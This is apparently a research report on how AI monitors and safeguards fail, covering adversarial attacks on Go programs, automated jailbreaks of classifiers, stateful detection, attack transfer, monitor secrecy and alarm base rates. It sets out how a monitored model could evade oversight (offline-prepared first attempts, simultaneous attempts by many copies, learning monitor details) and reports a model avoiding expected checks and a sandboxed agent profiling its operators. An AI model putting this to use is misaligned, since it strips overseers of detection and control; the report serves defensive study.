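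Researchers trained a new attacker against the corrected version of KataGo, using 14% of KataGo's training compute. The attacker found a different weakness, in how KataGo judges large groups of stones that form a ring. It won 95.7% of games against a version that searched 4,096 steps before each move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. The original program, without the added rule, still lost 72% of 50 games when it searched ten million steps per move, which takes more than an hour on good home hardware.

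The attacker played Go so badly that human amateurs easily beat it, but it still defeated a program much stronger than those amateurs. An attacker can therefore defeat a more capable system if it has had the chance to find a particular weakness. So a developer can't assume that a monitor is safe just because it is more capable than the model it watches.

KataGo's developer began training it on positions that showed the ring weakness. Wang and colleagues, and later Tseng and colleagues, trained new attackers against the improved versions. Tseng and colleagues also tried two defences of their own. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training the defender for nine rounds. In the other, they built a Go program on a different type of neural network, in case the original type caused the weakness.

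| Defended program | Search steps per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on some ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, after more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, after still more | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo variant after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

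The win rates do not form a trend, because the attackers had different amounts of training and the defenders searched to different depths. The defences made some attacks require more compute, but none made the programs safe. Tseng and colleagues trained one attacker from an early starting point against the variant that had gone through nine rounds. Using less than 5% of the defender's training compute, this attacker won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 steps. After further training, it won only 4% when the defender searched 4,096 steps. The 42% in the table came from a different attacker, which had gone through all nine rounds and used 26% of the defender's compute.

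Each defence worked well against the attack that had prompted it. Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training against them, which is encouraging for developers who can discover attacks before their opponents do. But most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring weakness, which a person can quickly learn to avoid. Even after seeing many examples, the programs had not learned the general idea.

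The Go example shows that being superhuman at a task doesn't make a system robust, even under favourable conditions. It is weaker evidence about how easily an attacker would find the weakness without a copy to practise on. Wang and colleagues' attacker won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs it had never played before. KataGo had also been public since 2019 and many professionals used it, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before their deliberate search.

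### Capability and robustness in language models

Evidence from language models supports the same conclusion. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition in which security researchers competed for money by trying to make AI agents break their rules, so the attacks came from motivated people and not only from an automated program. In that competition, AISI found almost no link between models' scientific knowledge and their resistance to attack (R² = 0.097).

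The figure does not isolate the effect of capability, because developers put uneven effort into safeguards. With equal effort, more capable models might be harder to attack, for example because they learn more from the same safety training. But AISI adds that a more capable system can be easier to attack if its safeguards lag behind, because a weaker monitoring model may not understand everything the main model does. This is a particular concern for AI control, where a developer may choose an older, weaker model as the monitor because it is less likely to be misaligned.

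### Models that supervise other models

Adam Gleave and colleagues at FAR.AI drew the connection to supervision in 2023, in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*. They observe that most plans for aligning a powerful model use other models to train or check it. If those helpers have exploitable errors, the powerful model may exploit them and cause the plan to fail. Whether this happens depends on how well the model can find the errors and how strong its incentive is to do so.

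By this reasoning, the danger is greatest when the helper's verdicts feed into training. Training then reinforces whatever behaviour the helper scores highly, including behaviour it scores highly by mistake. Training can therefore find the helper's errors even if the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone, much as Wang and colleagues' training process found errors in KataGo. Gleave and colleagues rate this risk as high, and as low to medium for tools that only audit a model, though these ratings are judgements, not measurements.

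They also put a 20% chance on the problem being solved before transformative AI, 45% on it being solved afterwards and 35% on it never being solved. By "solved" they meant that nobody could in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. They thought a late solution possible partly because cryptography went through decades of broken ciphers before the current standard, which has withstood scrutiny since 2001. They contrasted the clear improvement in ordinary software security with how alarmingly easy attacks on machine learning often were. That contrast has weakened since 2023, now that the best-defended chatbots can withstand more than a thousand hours of expert attack.

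Most of the argument also applies to monitors, because developers fit them to examples too and cannot test them on every possible action. It therefore adds support for the existence claim. But a company can finish training an agent before it chooses the monitor, and it can change the monitor later without telling the agent. A monitored model therefore does not automatically get to move second, an advantage that attackers had in the experiments on defences.

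Gleave and colleagues concede that a model would find it hard to fool a one-off check at the end of training, because it would know little about the check and could not practise. But they expect that if an expensive model failed the check, the company would usually adjust the training and test again rather than abandon the model, which would give it more chances. Even a few chances could matter. A Go player on their team, who already knew the strategy that beat KataGo, needed only a few games of trial and error to adapt it and win frequently against Leela Zero.

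## Feedback and repeated attempts

The Go player who beat Leela Zero needed only a few games of practice, but people who attack well-defended chatbots usually need thousands of attempts. The implications of jailbreaks for monitors depend partly on how many failed attempts precede each success, and on whether a monitored model could fail that many times without being stopped.

### AISI's automated attack

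The best figures on trial and error come from AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani et al., February 2026). The paper describes an automated attack on two of the best-defended systems in public use, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the input classifier for OpenAI's GPT-5. After each query, the only feedback was whether the classifier had flagged it. Finding a jailbreak took about 660,000 queries and cost $330 for Anthropic's classifiers, and took about 800,000 queries and cost $210 for OpenAI's.

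Both jailbreaks were universal, meaning they worked on a range of questions about biological misuse that the program had not used in its search. Davies and colleagues scored the answers by checking for specific technical details. Both systems scored 0% before the attack. With the jailbreaks, the average score among queries that got an answer was 25.5% for the model behind Anthropic's classifiers, or 68% with extra prompting, and 75.6% for GPT-5.

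The prices cover only the queries. Developing the attack took months, and UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with help from its inventors. The program had to beat only the classifiers, because AISI got past the models' own refusals with a jailbreak that a person had found. Anthropic had designed its classifiers mainly to stop less skilled attackers with smaller budgets. It has probably changed them since, because AISI attacked the version that guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late November 2025, whereas Cunningham and colleagues measured their final system on live traffic from December. Both companies have reproduced the attack and developed countermeasures.

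AISI's accounts were exempt from bans, which is the most important condition for monitoring. Davies and colleagues write that the attack triggers so many flags that a range of systems would ban the sender under realistic conditions. At 100 queries a day, it would take 18 years to send 660,000. Bounty hunters sent fewer than 660,000 queries to Anthropic's two-stage system during its entire bounty programme.

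Suppose, for illustration, that the classifier flagged a tenth of those 660,000 queries and that a person reviewed the account after only one flag in 10,000. The chance that nobody had reviewed it by the end of the search would be about 0.1%. An attacker who makes this many attempts is likely to go unnoticed only if the defender reviews almost none of the failures.

The feedback was essential too. In a preliminary test against a much simpler classifier, the program succeeded after 25,000 to 30,000 queries, while random guessing never did. So a yes or no per attempt can be enough to break a defence that has withstood thousands of hours of human effort, if the attacker can make hundreds of thousands of attempts. The experiment has little bearing on an attacker who must stop after ten failures, or even a thousand.

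### Looking across many interactions

A filter that judges one exchange at a time treats each query as if it were the sender's first, even if the sender has already failed 10,000 times that morning. Davies and colleagues doubt that better filters of this kind can fully prevent their attack. They recommend adding "batch-level" monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many interactions. The attacker then has to hide the search for a working prompt as well as the final attempt, and every failure adds to the evidence.

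Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, express the attacker's problem as a cost:

cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged.

Here Q_total is the number of queries and Q_flagged the number that the classifier flags. The attacker loses a small amount, c₀, on every query and an additional c_flagged on each flagged one, which may be the loss of an account. Researchers had been designing attacks to keep Q_total low. When Debenedetti and colleagues ran six such attacks on an image classifier, it flagged at least half of the queries in each of them, and 84% in one. They then redesigned some of the attacks and reduced the flagged queries by a factor of between 1.5 and 7.3. But one version reduced them by less than half and needed at least 350 times as many unflagged queries. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) points out that even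 the stealthy attacks caused a few hundred flags, which is more than enough to alert a defender.

Defences that use a sender's history date from 2019. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes a system that stores the images each account sends to a classifier and compares every new image with the 50 most similar stored ones. If the new image is too close to them on average, the system reports an attack and the operator cancels the account. Chen, Carlini and Wagner set the threshold so that about 0.1% of ordinary images would trigger a report. Two standard attacks still succeeded every time, but one caused 288 reports on average and the other 6,377, and the attacker would have lost an account with each report.

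For both attacks, the system made about one report for every 51 queries. It needs 50 earlier images before it can report, so it caught these attackers almost as early as it could. Attackers who knew about the defence and tried to disguise their searches did better, but Chen and colleagues could not find a way to defeat it completely. They also suggested waiting for a random number of further queries before banning an account, so that the attacker could not tell which query had triggered the report.

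*Blacklight* (2020) argued that a persistent attacker could evade per-account monitoring by using many accounts, and proposed a defence that compares each query with those of all users. The paper reported that none of the attacks it tested succeeded. It estimated that an attacker who waited for the system to clear its records each day would need about three years to complete an attack.

Three years later, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) broke Blacklight, the 2019 defence and two others in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks*. Their attacks raised the success rate against the best of the four from close to zero to almost 100%, and still succeeded at a high rate against several modified defences. Whenever a defence rejected a query or banned an account, the attacker learned something about what that defence flagged as suspicious.

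A detector that looks at history therefore still makes errors that an attacker can search for. It can also mistake ordinary use for an attack. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera, which are harmless but so similar that some of these defences may flag them. The attacks by Feng and colleagues, however, depended on visible reactions. If a company records an alarm and lets the agent carry on under closer watch, the agent learns much less from it but may do more harm in the meantime.

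### Linking the attempts

User histories also help with language models, though less decisively. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested attacks in which no single request looks harmful. Their defence kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and had a model judge them together. They measured detection by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one (0.5 for guessing). Judging users instead of single requests raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with the stronger of two judging models, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the weaker one. An attacker who adapted to the defence could still raise its false-positive rate considerably.

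Brown and colleagues assumed that a company can trace all of a user's requests to that user. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, dropped this assumption and let attackers use accounts that the company could not link to each other. They required each defence to block no more than 1% of harmless requests that resembled the attack and no more than 0.5% of unrelated traffic. All ten defences they tested either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded these limits. An attacker who adapted to which requests got through succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one who used a fixed approach.

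An attacker who learned nothing along the way still succeeded in 47.2% of cases, which is a reason not to put too much weight on feedback. But Sun and colleagues describe an ideal defender who knows which answers end up with the same person and could stop every attack without blocking any harmless requests. They conclude that an effective defence needs something beyond the text of the requests, such as a reliable way to link identities or a real cost for creating new ones.

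A company that monitors its own agents already has much of this information. It gives the agents their tasks, keeps their transcripts and knows which sessions run the same model. A monitored model normally cannot open a new account after a failed attempt. If the company withdraws the model after one serious attempt, it stops every copy at once, whereas a chatbot provider cannot stop all jailbreakers at once. The company loses this advantage if it ignores the alarm or puts the same model back to work after a small correction.

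### The chance of succeeding before being noticed

A short calculation shows how much the response to failures matters. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and *r* the chance that somebody notices a failed one and puts an end to the attempts. Each attempt then has three possible outcomes:

- It succeeds, with probability *p*.
- It fails and somebody notices, with probability (1 − *p*)*r*.
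- It fails and nobody notices, with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). The attacker can then try again from the same position.

If *S* is the chance of succeeding before anyone notices, then

*S* = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)*S*,

because after an unnoticed failure the attacker's chance is *S* again. Solving for *S* gives

*S* = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*r*).

Bounty hunters found serious weaknesses in Anthropic's two-stage system at a rate of about 1 in 114,000 queries, which can serve as an example of a very low *p*. At that rate, if somebody notices 1% of failures, an attacker has about a 0.09% chance of succeeding before being noticed. An attacker who succeeds on 30% of attempts has about a 46% chance, even if somebody notices half of the failures.

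| Chance that one attempt succeeds | 0.1% of failures noticed | 1% noticed | 50% noticed | All noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 114,000 | 0.9% | 0.09% | 0.002% | 0.001% |
| 1% | 91% | 50% | 2% | 1% |
| 30% | 99.8% | 98% | 46% | 30% |

If nobody notices failures, *r* is zero and *S* is 100% for any *p* above zero. A bounty hunter is in nearly this position, which explains how jailbreaks can keep turning up even as each attempt becomes less likely to succeed. Sun and colleagues prove a related result for accounts that a company cannot link. If a defence may block only a small, fixed share of harmless requests, the attacker's chance of success approaches 100% as the number of retries grows, even against the best possible defence of the kind they consider.

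At the other extreme, somebody notices every failure, and *S* equals *p*. Better detection of failures can't push the attacker's chance of success below *p*, because an attacker who succeeds on the first attempt never produces a failure to detect.

The figure of 1 in 114,000 is a chance per bounty query, which is only a rough stand-in for an attempt. Many queries were probably small steps, such as a change of wording, so a complete attempt may have taken hundreds or thousands of them. If it took 1,000, the chance per complete attempt would be about 1 in 114. With 1% of failed attempts noticed, *S* would then be 47% instead of 0.09%. But if 1% of failed queries were noticed, an attempt that needed 1,000 of them would almost certainly be detected before it was finished. The formula therefore works only if *p* and *r* are counted in the same unit. For a monitored model the natural unit is a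 harmful action, and nobody has measured how many bounty queries correspond to one such action.

The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, which they rarely are. AISI's program improved as it ran, so its last queries were far more likely to succeed than its first. For an attacker that improves like this, a constant *p* gives the wrong answer, and early detection is more valuable than the formula implies. Dependence can also hurt the attacker. For example, "30%" might mean a 30% chance that the model's one plan always works against this monitor and a 70% chance that it never does. Trying again would then be useless, and the chance of success would be 30% even if no one noticed the failures.

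Finally, the formula assumes every failure is equally easy to notice and leaves out what happens after a success. A model that needs several harmful actions to achieve anything gives the monitor several chances to catch it, even if each action alone would probably get past the monitor.

### The best of many attackers

Reports of jailbreaks describe the most successful of the many people who tried. Davies and colleagues describe a challenge in which Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of an earlier version of its classifiers. Over seven days, participants spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats with the guarded model. Nearly all of them failed, but four got harmful answers to all eight questions, and one found a fully universal jailbreak.

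If each of *N* attackers independently has a chance *q* of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ. With 300 attackers who each have a 1% chance, that is 95%. Someone will therefore almost certainly break a defence that would stop nearly every individual attacker. The individual success rate is the relevant number for predicting what one monitored model will do, but published accounts of jailbreaks seldom include it.

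However, a company may run thousands of copies of a deployed model, which together could make more attempts than any bounty programme. How much the extra attempts help depends on how different they are. Three hundred people bring different training and habits, and one of them may think of something the rest would never have tried. Copies of one model are likely to have similar ideas, so if the first idea is bad, the other copies may add little, and if it is good, it may work for all of them. One would therefore expect extra attempts to produce fewer successes than they do among human attackers, and more cases in which either every copy gets through or none does.

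The formula assumes that attempts come one after another and that the company can react in between, but copies could also act at the same time. Suppose 100 copies each have an independent 1% chance of success. If they act in sequence and somebody notices half of the failures, the chance that one succeeds before a failure is noticed is about 2%. If all 100 act before anyone can respond, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. The company would almost certainly notice some of the dozens of failures, but it might do so too late. Copies would need some way to coordinate this, or a common reason to act at a particular moment. Still, the possibility is a reason for a company to consider how quickly it can stop all its agents, as well as how reliably it notices that one of them has misbehaved.

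### A good first attempt

These calculations are reassuring mostly because they assume that the attacker has to search for an attack that works. A model whose first attempt is good wouldn't need to search, so a defence that looks for repeated failures wouldn't detect it. Experience gained before deployment could give a model such an attempt. This possibility is the best reply to dismissing the jailbreak record on the grounds that jailbreakers get unlimited tries.

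Research on jailbreaks and image classifiers gives this reply some support. AISI's program needed hundreds of thousands of queries to find each jailbreak, but the jailbreaks then worked on questions it had never tried. Someone who received a finished jailbreak would benefit from the search without sending any of those queries. Chen and colleagues say that their defence "by definition can not detect zero-query attacks", which an attacker prepares offline, usually by practising on a different classifier. They describe these attacks as surprisingly effective, though not always successful, and propose combining their defence with one that handles them.

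Preparation against one system doesn't always carry over to another. The Go program trained to beat KataGo won only a small share of its games against Leela Zero, though even that rate would be too high if each game were an attempt at serious harm. How well a monitored model's first attempt works would depend on how closely the monitor resembles what the model has encountered before.

For this reason, tests of monitors should measure how often attacks succeed on the first attempt. The usual measures of jailbreaks are hours of work, the number of queries before the first success, or the share of defences that somebody eventually broke. These all depend on both the quality of an attacker's ideas and the number of chances to improve them. A test of first attempts would let the red team or attacking model prepare as a real attacker might, but give it no feedback from the monitor under test. It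 would count only the first attempt at each task.

Even a small test of this kind can reveal a serious problem. If the true rate is 30%, ten independent first attempts will include at least one success 97% of the time. Showing that the rate is below 1% with 95% confidence takes many more, since by the rule of three about 300 first attempts would all have to fail. Those attempts would also have to differ, because 300 copies of the same plan against the same monitor would amount to little more than one test.

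## What the attacker knows about the defence

An attacker who knows how a defence works needs fewer attempts to get past it, and may succeed on the first. In the main tests of jailbreaks and defences, attackers' knowledge ranged from almost nothing about the defence to all of its parameters. How far the results of these tests apply to a monitored model depends partly on what that model could know about its monitor.

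### Levels of access

An attacker with access only to outputs can send inputs and see the responses, as any user can. An attacker with partial knowledge also has some inside information, such as the rules the defence applies or the score it gives each attempt. An attacker with full internals has the code and parameters and can study the defence without querying it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a recent case of partial knowledge, in which AISI attacked the safeguards of the GPT-5.6 Sol model.

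| Access | Tests of this kind |
|---|---|
| Outputs only | Timm and colleagues' 1,500 attacks on leading models; AISI's automated attack on Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers |
| Partial knowledge | AISI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol; the automated search by Nasr and colleagues, which received each detector's confidence score |
| Full internals | The attacks on image classifiers by Athalye and colleagues and by Tramèr and colleagues |

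Not all successful jailbreaks relied on privileged access. AISI's automated attack succeeded with access to outputs only, though it needed hundreds of thousands of queries. Attackers can often make up for missing knowledge with more attempts, but this is risky for a monitored model if each failure may raise an alarm.

### What expertise adds

General skill at attacking language models is different from knowledge of a particular defence, and the search by Timm and colleagues shows how much that skill can add. Against the two weaker models, attacks their expert picked were 12 and 26 times as likely to be universal in at least one domain as attacks drawn at random from the same building blocks.

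| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Expert rate divided by random rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | 26 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | – |

Skill matters most when a failed attempt can get the attacker stopped. Suppose somebody notices half of all failed attempts and stops the attacker the first time they notice one. An attacker who chose attacks at random against Gemini would have about a 3.5% chance of succeeding before being stopped. With the expert's attacks, the chance would be about 63% if attempts were independent, and a single attempt would succeed 46% of the time.

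The expert's attacks were not tailored to any one model or domain. Timm and colleagues found that the expert relied on a small set of effective building blocks, whereas random search included many that had no effect or made an attack worse. Much of the expert's advantage therefore came from leaving out the ineffective ones. A monitored model trained on enough text about attacks on language models might be able to do the same, even with no information about its own monitor.

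Expertise mostly made attacks on the same weak points more effective. Across the ten combinations of domain and weak model, the success rates of random and expert attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert did not uncover a different kind of vulnerability. But the expert used the same 67 building blocks as the random attacks, and so had little opportunity to find one.

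The zeros also don't rule out that expertise helps against the two strong models. If one random attack in 10,000 worked and an expert could raise that rate 26-fold, there would still be about a 27% chance that all 500 expert attacks failed. AISI's testers, who could adapt their attacks and had inside information, did break GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The GPT-5.6 Sol tests

Sol's safeguards include fast classifiers that pick out conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. A second model then reasons about whether an answer breaks OpenAI's policy and blocks it if so. AISI tested these safeguards over several rounds and reported the jailbreaks it found so that OpenAI could strengthen the system. In every round it found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, often within hours. Some worked throughout long tasks in which Sol looked for software vulnerabilities and developed exploits, and they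 appeared to leave its abilities intact.

By the launch on July 9, 2026, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and fix the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. As of late October, AISI's blog listed no post on these tests, so the finding comes from OpenAI, which had no obvious reason to exaggerate it.

OpenAI adds that AISI had help real attackers would not have. The testers could read the second model's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, and could see the classifiers' labels while they worked. In earlier tests of biological safeguards, OpenAI had also given AISI versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and switched off some protections so that AISI could examine parts of the system separately.

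Access of this kind can greatly shorten a search. Suppose a system has three layers, each of which independently lets through one attempt in 100. An attacker who learns only whether an attempt got past all three needs a million attempts on average. An attacker who can see which layers an attempt got past, and can keep what works against one while searching for a way past the next, needs about 300. Real layers are not independent, and a solution for one may spoil a solution for another, so the reduction would usually be smaller. The example still shows why a search that took AISI "hours" could take an outsider much longer.

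But access only helps an attacker find weaknesses that are already there. AISI's results are strong evidence that Sol had universal jailbreaks, but much weaker evidence about how long an ordinary attacker would need to find one. OpenAI reports no comparison with a similar team attacking the same safeguards without that access, which would be needed to measure its effect. According to The Decoder, AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, Sol's predecessor. If the testers had more help with Sol, its safeguards could be stronger than GPT-5.5's even though the jailbreaks took a similar time to develop.

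Someone who copied published methods would probably have struggled to find a universal jailbreak for Sol, since none of FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks produced one in the week after its launch. A skilled team without inside information might succeed given enough time, but it would risk losing its accounts. Someone who gets hold of a finished jailbreak wouldn't need inside information, even if its inventor used some to find it. The jailbreak would work until OpenAI fixed the weakness or banned the account.

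OpenAI also ran its own automated search for universal jailbreaks, using computing time equivalent to more than 700,000 hours on one A100 chip. It tested the best jailbreak on a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, Sol completed 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced its capability. With the safeguards on, the success rate was 10.0% at first and 0% after OpenAI strengthened them. The 0% result covers only that one attack, and AISI's repeated successes are a reason not to generalise from it. OpenAI has since said that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than Sol, citing offline tests and further attacks by its own staff and outsiders.

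### When attacks carry over between models

An attacker who can't study a defence may be able to practise on something similar. This helps only if attacks transfer, meaning that an attack developed against one model also works on another. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) compares attacks on a model's input with attacks on its internal representations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer.

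They first prove that if two models give the same output for every input, an input that fools one must also fool the other, however differently the two work inside. A change to the internals that fools one model need not fool the other. If the second model's representations are a randomly rotated version of the first's, the change that most damages the first has, on average, only about √(2/(π*H*)) times as large an effect on the second, where *H* is the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, the effect is a little over 1% as large.

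Real models never match exactly, but the experiments showed much the same pattern. Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting points. Attacks on the input worked about as well, or slightly less well, on classifiers that weren't used to develop them. Attacks on the internals mostly failed to transfer, both between these classifiers and between language models.

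Gupta and colleagues also developed text jailbreaks against pairs of models that handle both text and images, then tried them on 14 other models. The success rate of a single jailbreak ranged from 0% on some models to 100% on others. Jailbreaks showed some sign of transferring better between models built on the same language model.

A monitored model can normally influence only what its monitor reads, so any attack it prepared would be of the kind that can transfer. If the range of results in these experiments is any guide, an attack practised on another system might work very well against the monitor or be useless, and the model couldn't tell which without trying it. A monitor from the same family of models might be easier to predict, because the monitored model could use its own judgement of an action as a guide to the monitor's, which is a reason to consider monitors from a different family.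 However, Gupta and colleagues measured whether models gave harmful answers, not whether monitors missed harmful actions, so transfer rates might not be the same for monitors.

The general ideas behind attacks may also transfer better than their exact wording. Timm and colleagues rewrote most of the methods they collected, because they expected developers to have blocked the widely shared versions. Blocking known attacks word for word would therefore give a developer little protection against a model that understood why they worked.

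### Secrecy and its limits

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtained a full description of it. Only the key should need to stay secret, because its users can easily change it. The modern version of this principle is to assume that the adversary knows the design. Designs leak and are hard to replace. A secret design also gets less outside scrutiny, so its owner may be slow to learn of a flaw.

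The principle implies that developers should test a monitor against attackers who know everything about it. A monitor that passes such a test doesn't depend on secrecy. OpenAI partly did this when it gave AISI the wording of its policy and the reasoning of the model that applied it. It also withheld from the public details of its safeguards that could help attackers, which is consistent with such testing because a company can prepare for a leak and still try to prevent one.

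Monitors have no exact equivalent of a cipher key, though a company could keep its choice of monitor secret. Suppose it picks one of five monitors at random, and the monitored model has five plans, each of which would get past a different one. A model that knows which monitor is in use is certain to succeed on its first attempt, while one that doesn't know has a 20% chance. That is a large reduction, but a 20% chance of serious harm is still far too high. A modern cipher key, by comparison, has at least 2¹²⁸ possible values, so a lucky guess is practically impossible. And if one plan gets past all five monitors, keeping the choice secret doesn't help. The protection from secrecy therefore depends on how different the monitors' errors are.

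### What a monitored model might know

Someone attacking a public chatbot can read what the developer publishes, try the product for months and compare notes with other people. A monitored model may have read much of the same material during training. For example, OpenAI has said publicly that it monitors the full record of what Astra and similar models do inside the company, including their reasoning, and later models may well learn this from their training data.

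A model that knew this much would expect a monitor and know what the monitor could see. It would not necessarily know which model was monitoring it or what instructions that model had. It also would not know the threshold, meaning how suspicious an action has to look before the monitor raises an alarm, or whether one of its own earlier actions had crossed it. Sol's testers at AISI had access to much of this kind of information.

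An agent working inside a company may know more about the defence than most jailbreakers ever do if it can open the files that contain the monitor's instructions. Agents can learn a lot even in a restricted setting. In April 2026, AISI described placing an agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from other systems. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the organisation's research. The experiment wasn't about monitors, but a company that hasn't checked what its agents can find out should not assume that they know only what it has told them.

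A model can also guess how it is being monitored. OpenAI reports that AISI saw signs of Sol anticipating how it might be monitored, and in some cases taking more sophisticated steps than GPT-5.5 to avoid the checks it expected. But in one of Apollo Research's tests, Sol was completely mistaken about the purpose of the test in about 70% of samples. A model that was equally mistaken about its monitor might hide something the monitor would have ignored and leave the real evidence in view.

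A company would be unwise to count on such mistakes, since Terekhov and colleagues found that monitors can fail badly against a model that knows about them. It could measure how much it relies on secrecy by testing the monitor with two equally skilled red teams, one that knows the monitor's model, instructions and threshold and one that knows only what the company has published. If the informed team did far better, the company would have to protect those details from its own agents as carefully as it protects its passwords.

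## Alarms, audit budgets and detection over many actions

A company that hides its monitor's details from its agents still has to decide how suspicious an action must look to trigger an alarm, and how many alarms people will review. These decisions can affect a monitored model's chances of avoiding detection as much as the monitor's quality does. A chatbot provider decides differently because a false alarm has different consequences for it.

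### Setting the threshold

A detector usually gives each item a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises the detection rate (the share of harmful items flagged) but also the false-positive rate (the share of harmless items flagged). If the threshold is so low that the detector flags everything, both rates are 100%. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the two rates at every threshold. Changing the threshold only moves the detector along its curve, so improving one rate without worsening the other requires a better detector.

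Anthropic's chat filters show how much the threshold matters. Sharma and colleagues put a prototype through more than 3,000 hours of red-teaming. No report from the red-teamers contained answers to all ten test questions, but the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which few customers would accept. An improved version with the same rules refused about 1.74%. Sharma and colleagues then built a filter for chemical weapons alone, which raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. The 3,000 hours of red-teaming and the 0.38-point increase come from different systems, although people often quote them together.

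Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.38% with their final system's refusal rate of 0.05% over a month of real traffic. This comparison overstates the improvement, because their own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of real traffic. The new system also did better against red-teamers, who found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, a little over a quarter of the rate for the older design. One vulnerability is weak evidence, but it suggests that Anthropic built a better detector rather than just moving the threshold.

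In both projects, Anthropic decided how many false alarms it could tolerate and then looked for the best detection within that limit. A chat filter more or less has to work this way, because when it raises a false alarm, it refuses a customer immediately, without anyone reviewing the case first.

A monitor that reads transcripts afterwards doesn't annoy customers, and its false alarms only take up reviewers' time. False alarms can also do little harm when a monitor blocks actions as they happen. When Claude Code's monitor blocks a command, the agent usually finds another way to do the job, so Anthropic estimates that a false alarm only makes the agent retry once. If the monitor blocks three commands in a row or 20 in one session, the system stops the agent and asks the user what to do, or ends the session if no user is there. Anthropic can therefore tolerate a false-positive rate of 0.4%,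 eight times the refusal rate of its chat filter.

The comparison is inexact because an agent may take hundreds of actions in a session, and each could trigger a false alarm. The payroll company Gusto found that about 10% of its sessions included a block, which Anthropic offers as evidence that the monitor is useful. But at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, false alarms on harmless commands alone would produce that figure if each session contained about 26 checked commands and the errors were independent.

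### Why most alarms are false

Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) explains why even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. It starts with a medical test that is correct for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. If a million people take the test, 99 of the 100 who are sick test positive, but so do 9,999 healthy people. A person who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being sick. Most people guess far higher because they overlook how rare the disease is, which is called the base-rate fallacy.

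The same reasoning gives the share of a monitor's alarms that are real. Let *b* be the base rate, meaning the share of all actions that are harmful, *t* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate. Bayes' rule then says

share of alarms that are real = *b* × *t* / (*b* × *t* + (1 − *b*) × *f*).

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which 10 are harmful, and its monitor flags 80% of harmful actions and 0.1% of harmless ones. These figures are invented but plausible for a good monitor. The monitor flags 8 of the 10 harmful actions and about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless ones. That makes about 1,008 alarms a day, of which about 0.8% are real.

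A better detection rate would hardly change the share of alarms that are real. If the monitor caught all 10 harmful actions, the share would be about 1%. If it instead made a tenth as many false alarms, the share would rise to 7%. Axelsson found the same pattern in an example of a small computer network. Each day, the network produced a million log records and suffered two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Most of the detectors he reviewed had false-positive rates well above this, in some cases by a factor of 1,000.

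The lack of an alarm is less reassuring than it looks. In the running example, 99.9998% of the actions that the monitor doesn't flag are harmless, but so are 99.999% of all actions, and the monitor misses two of the ten harmful ones.

The base rate could also be zero for a long time. If a company's models have never deliberately done anything harmful, its reviewers may see months of false alarms before the first real case of misalignment. Axelsson worried that if few alarms were real, a security officer would learn to ignore them all. He had no experiments from computer security, but research on operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most would stop trusting a device if half its alarms were false, and in the running example more than 99% are false.

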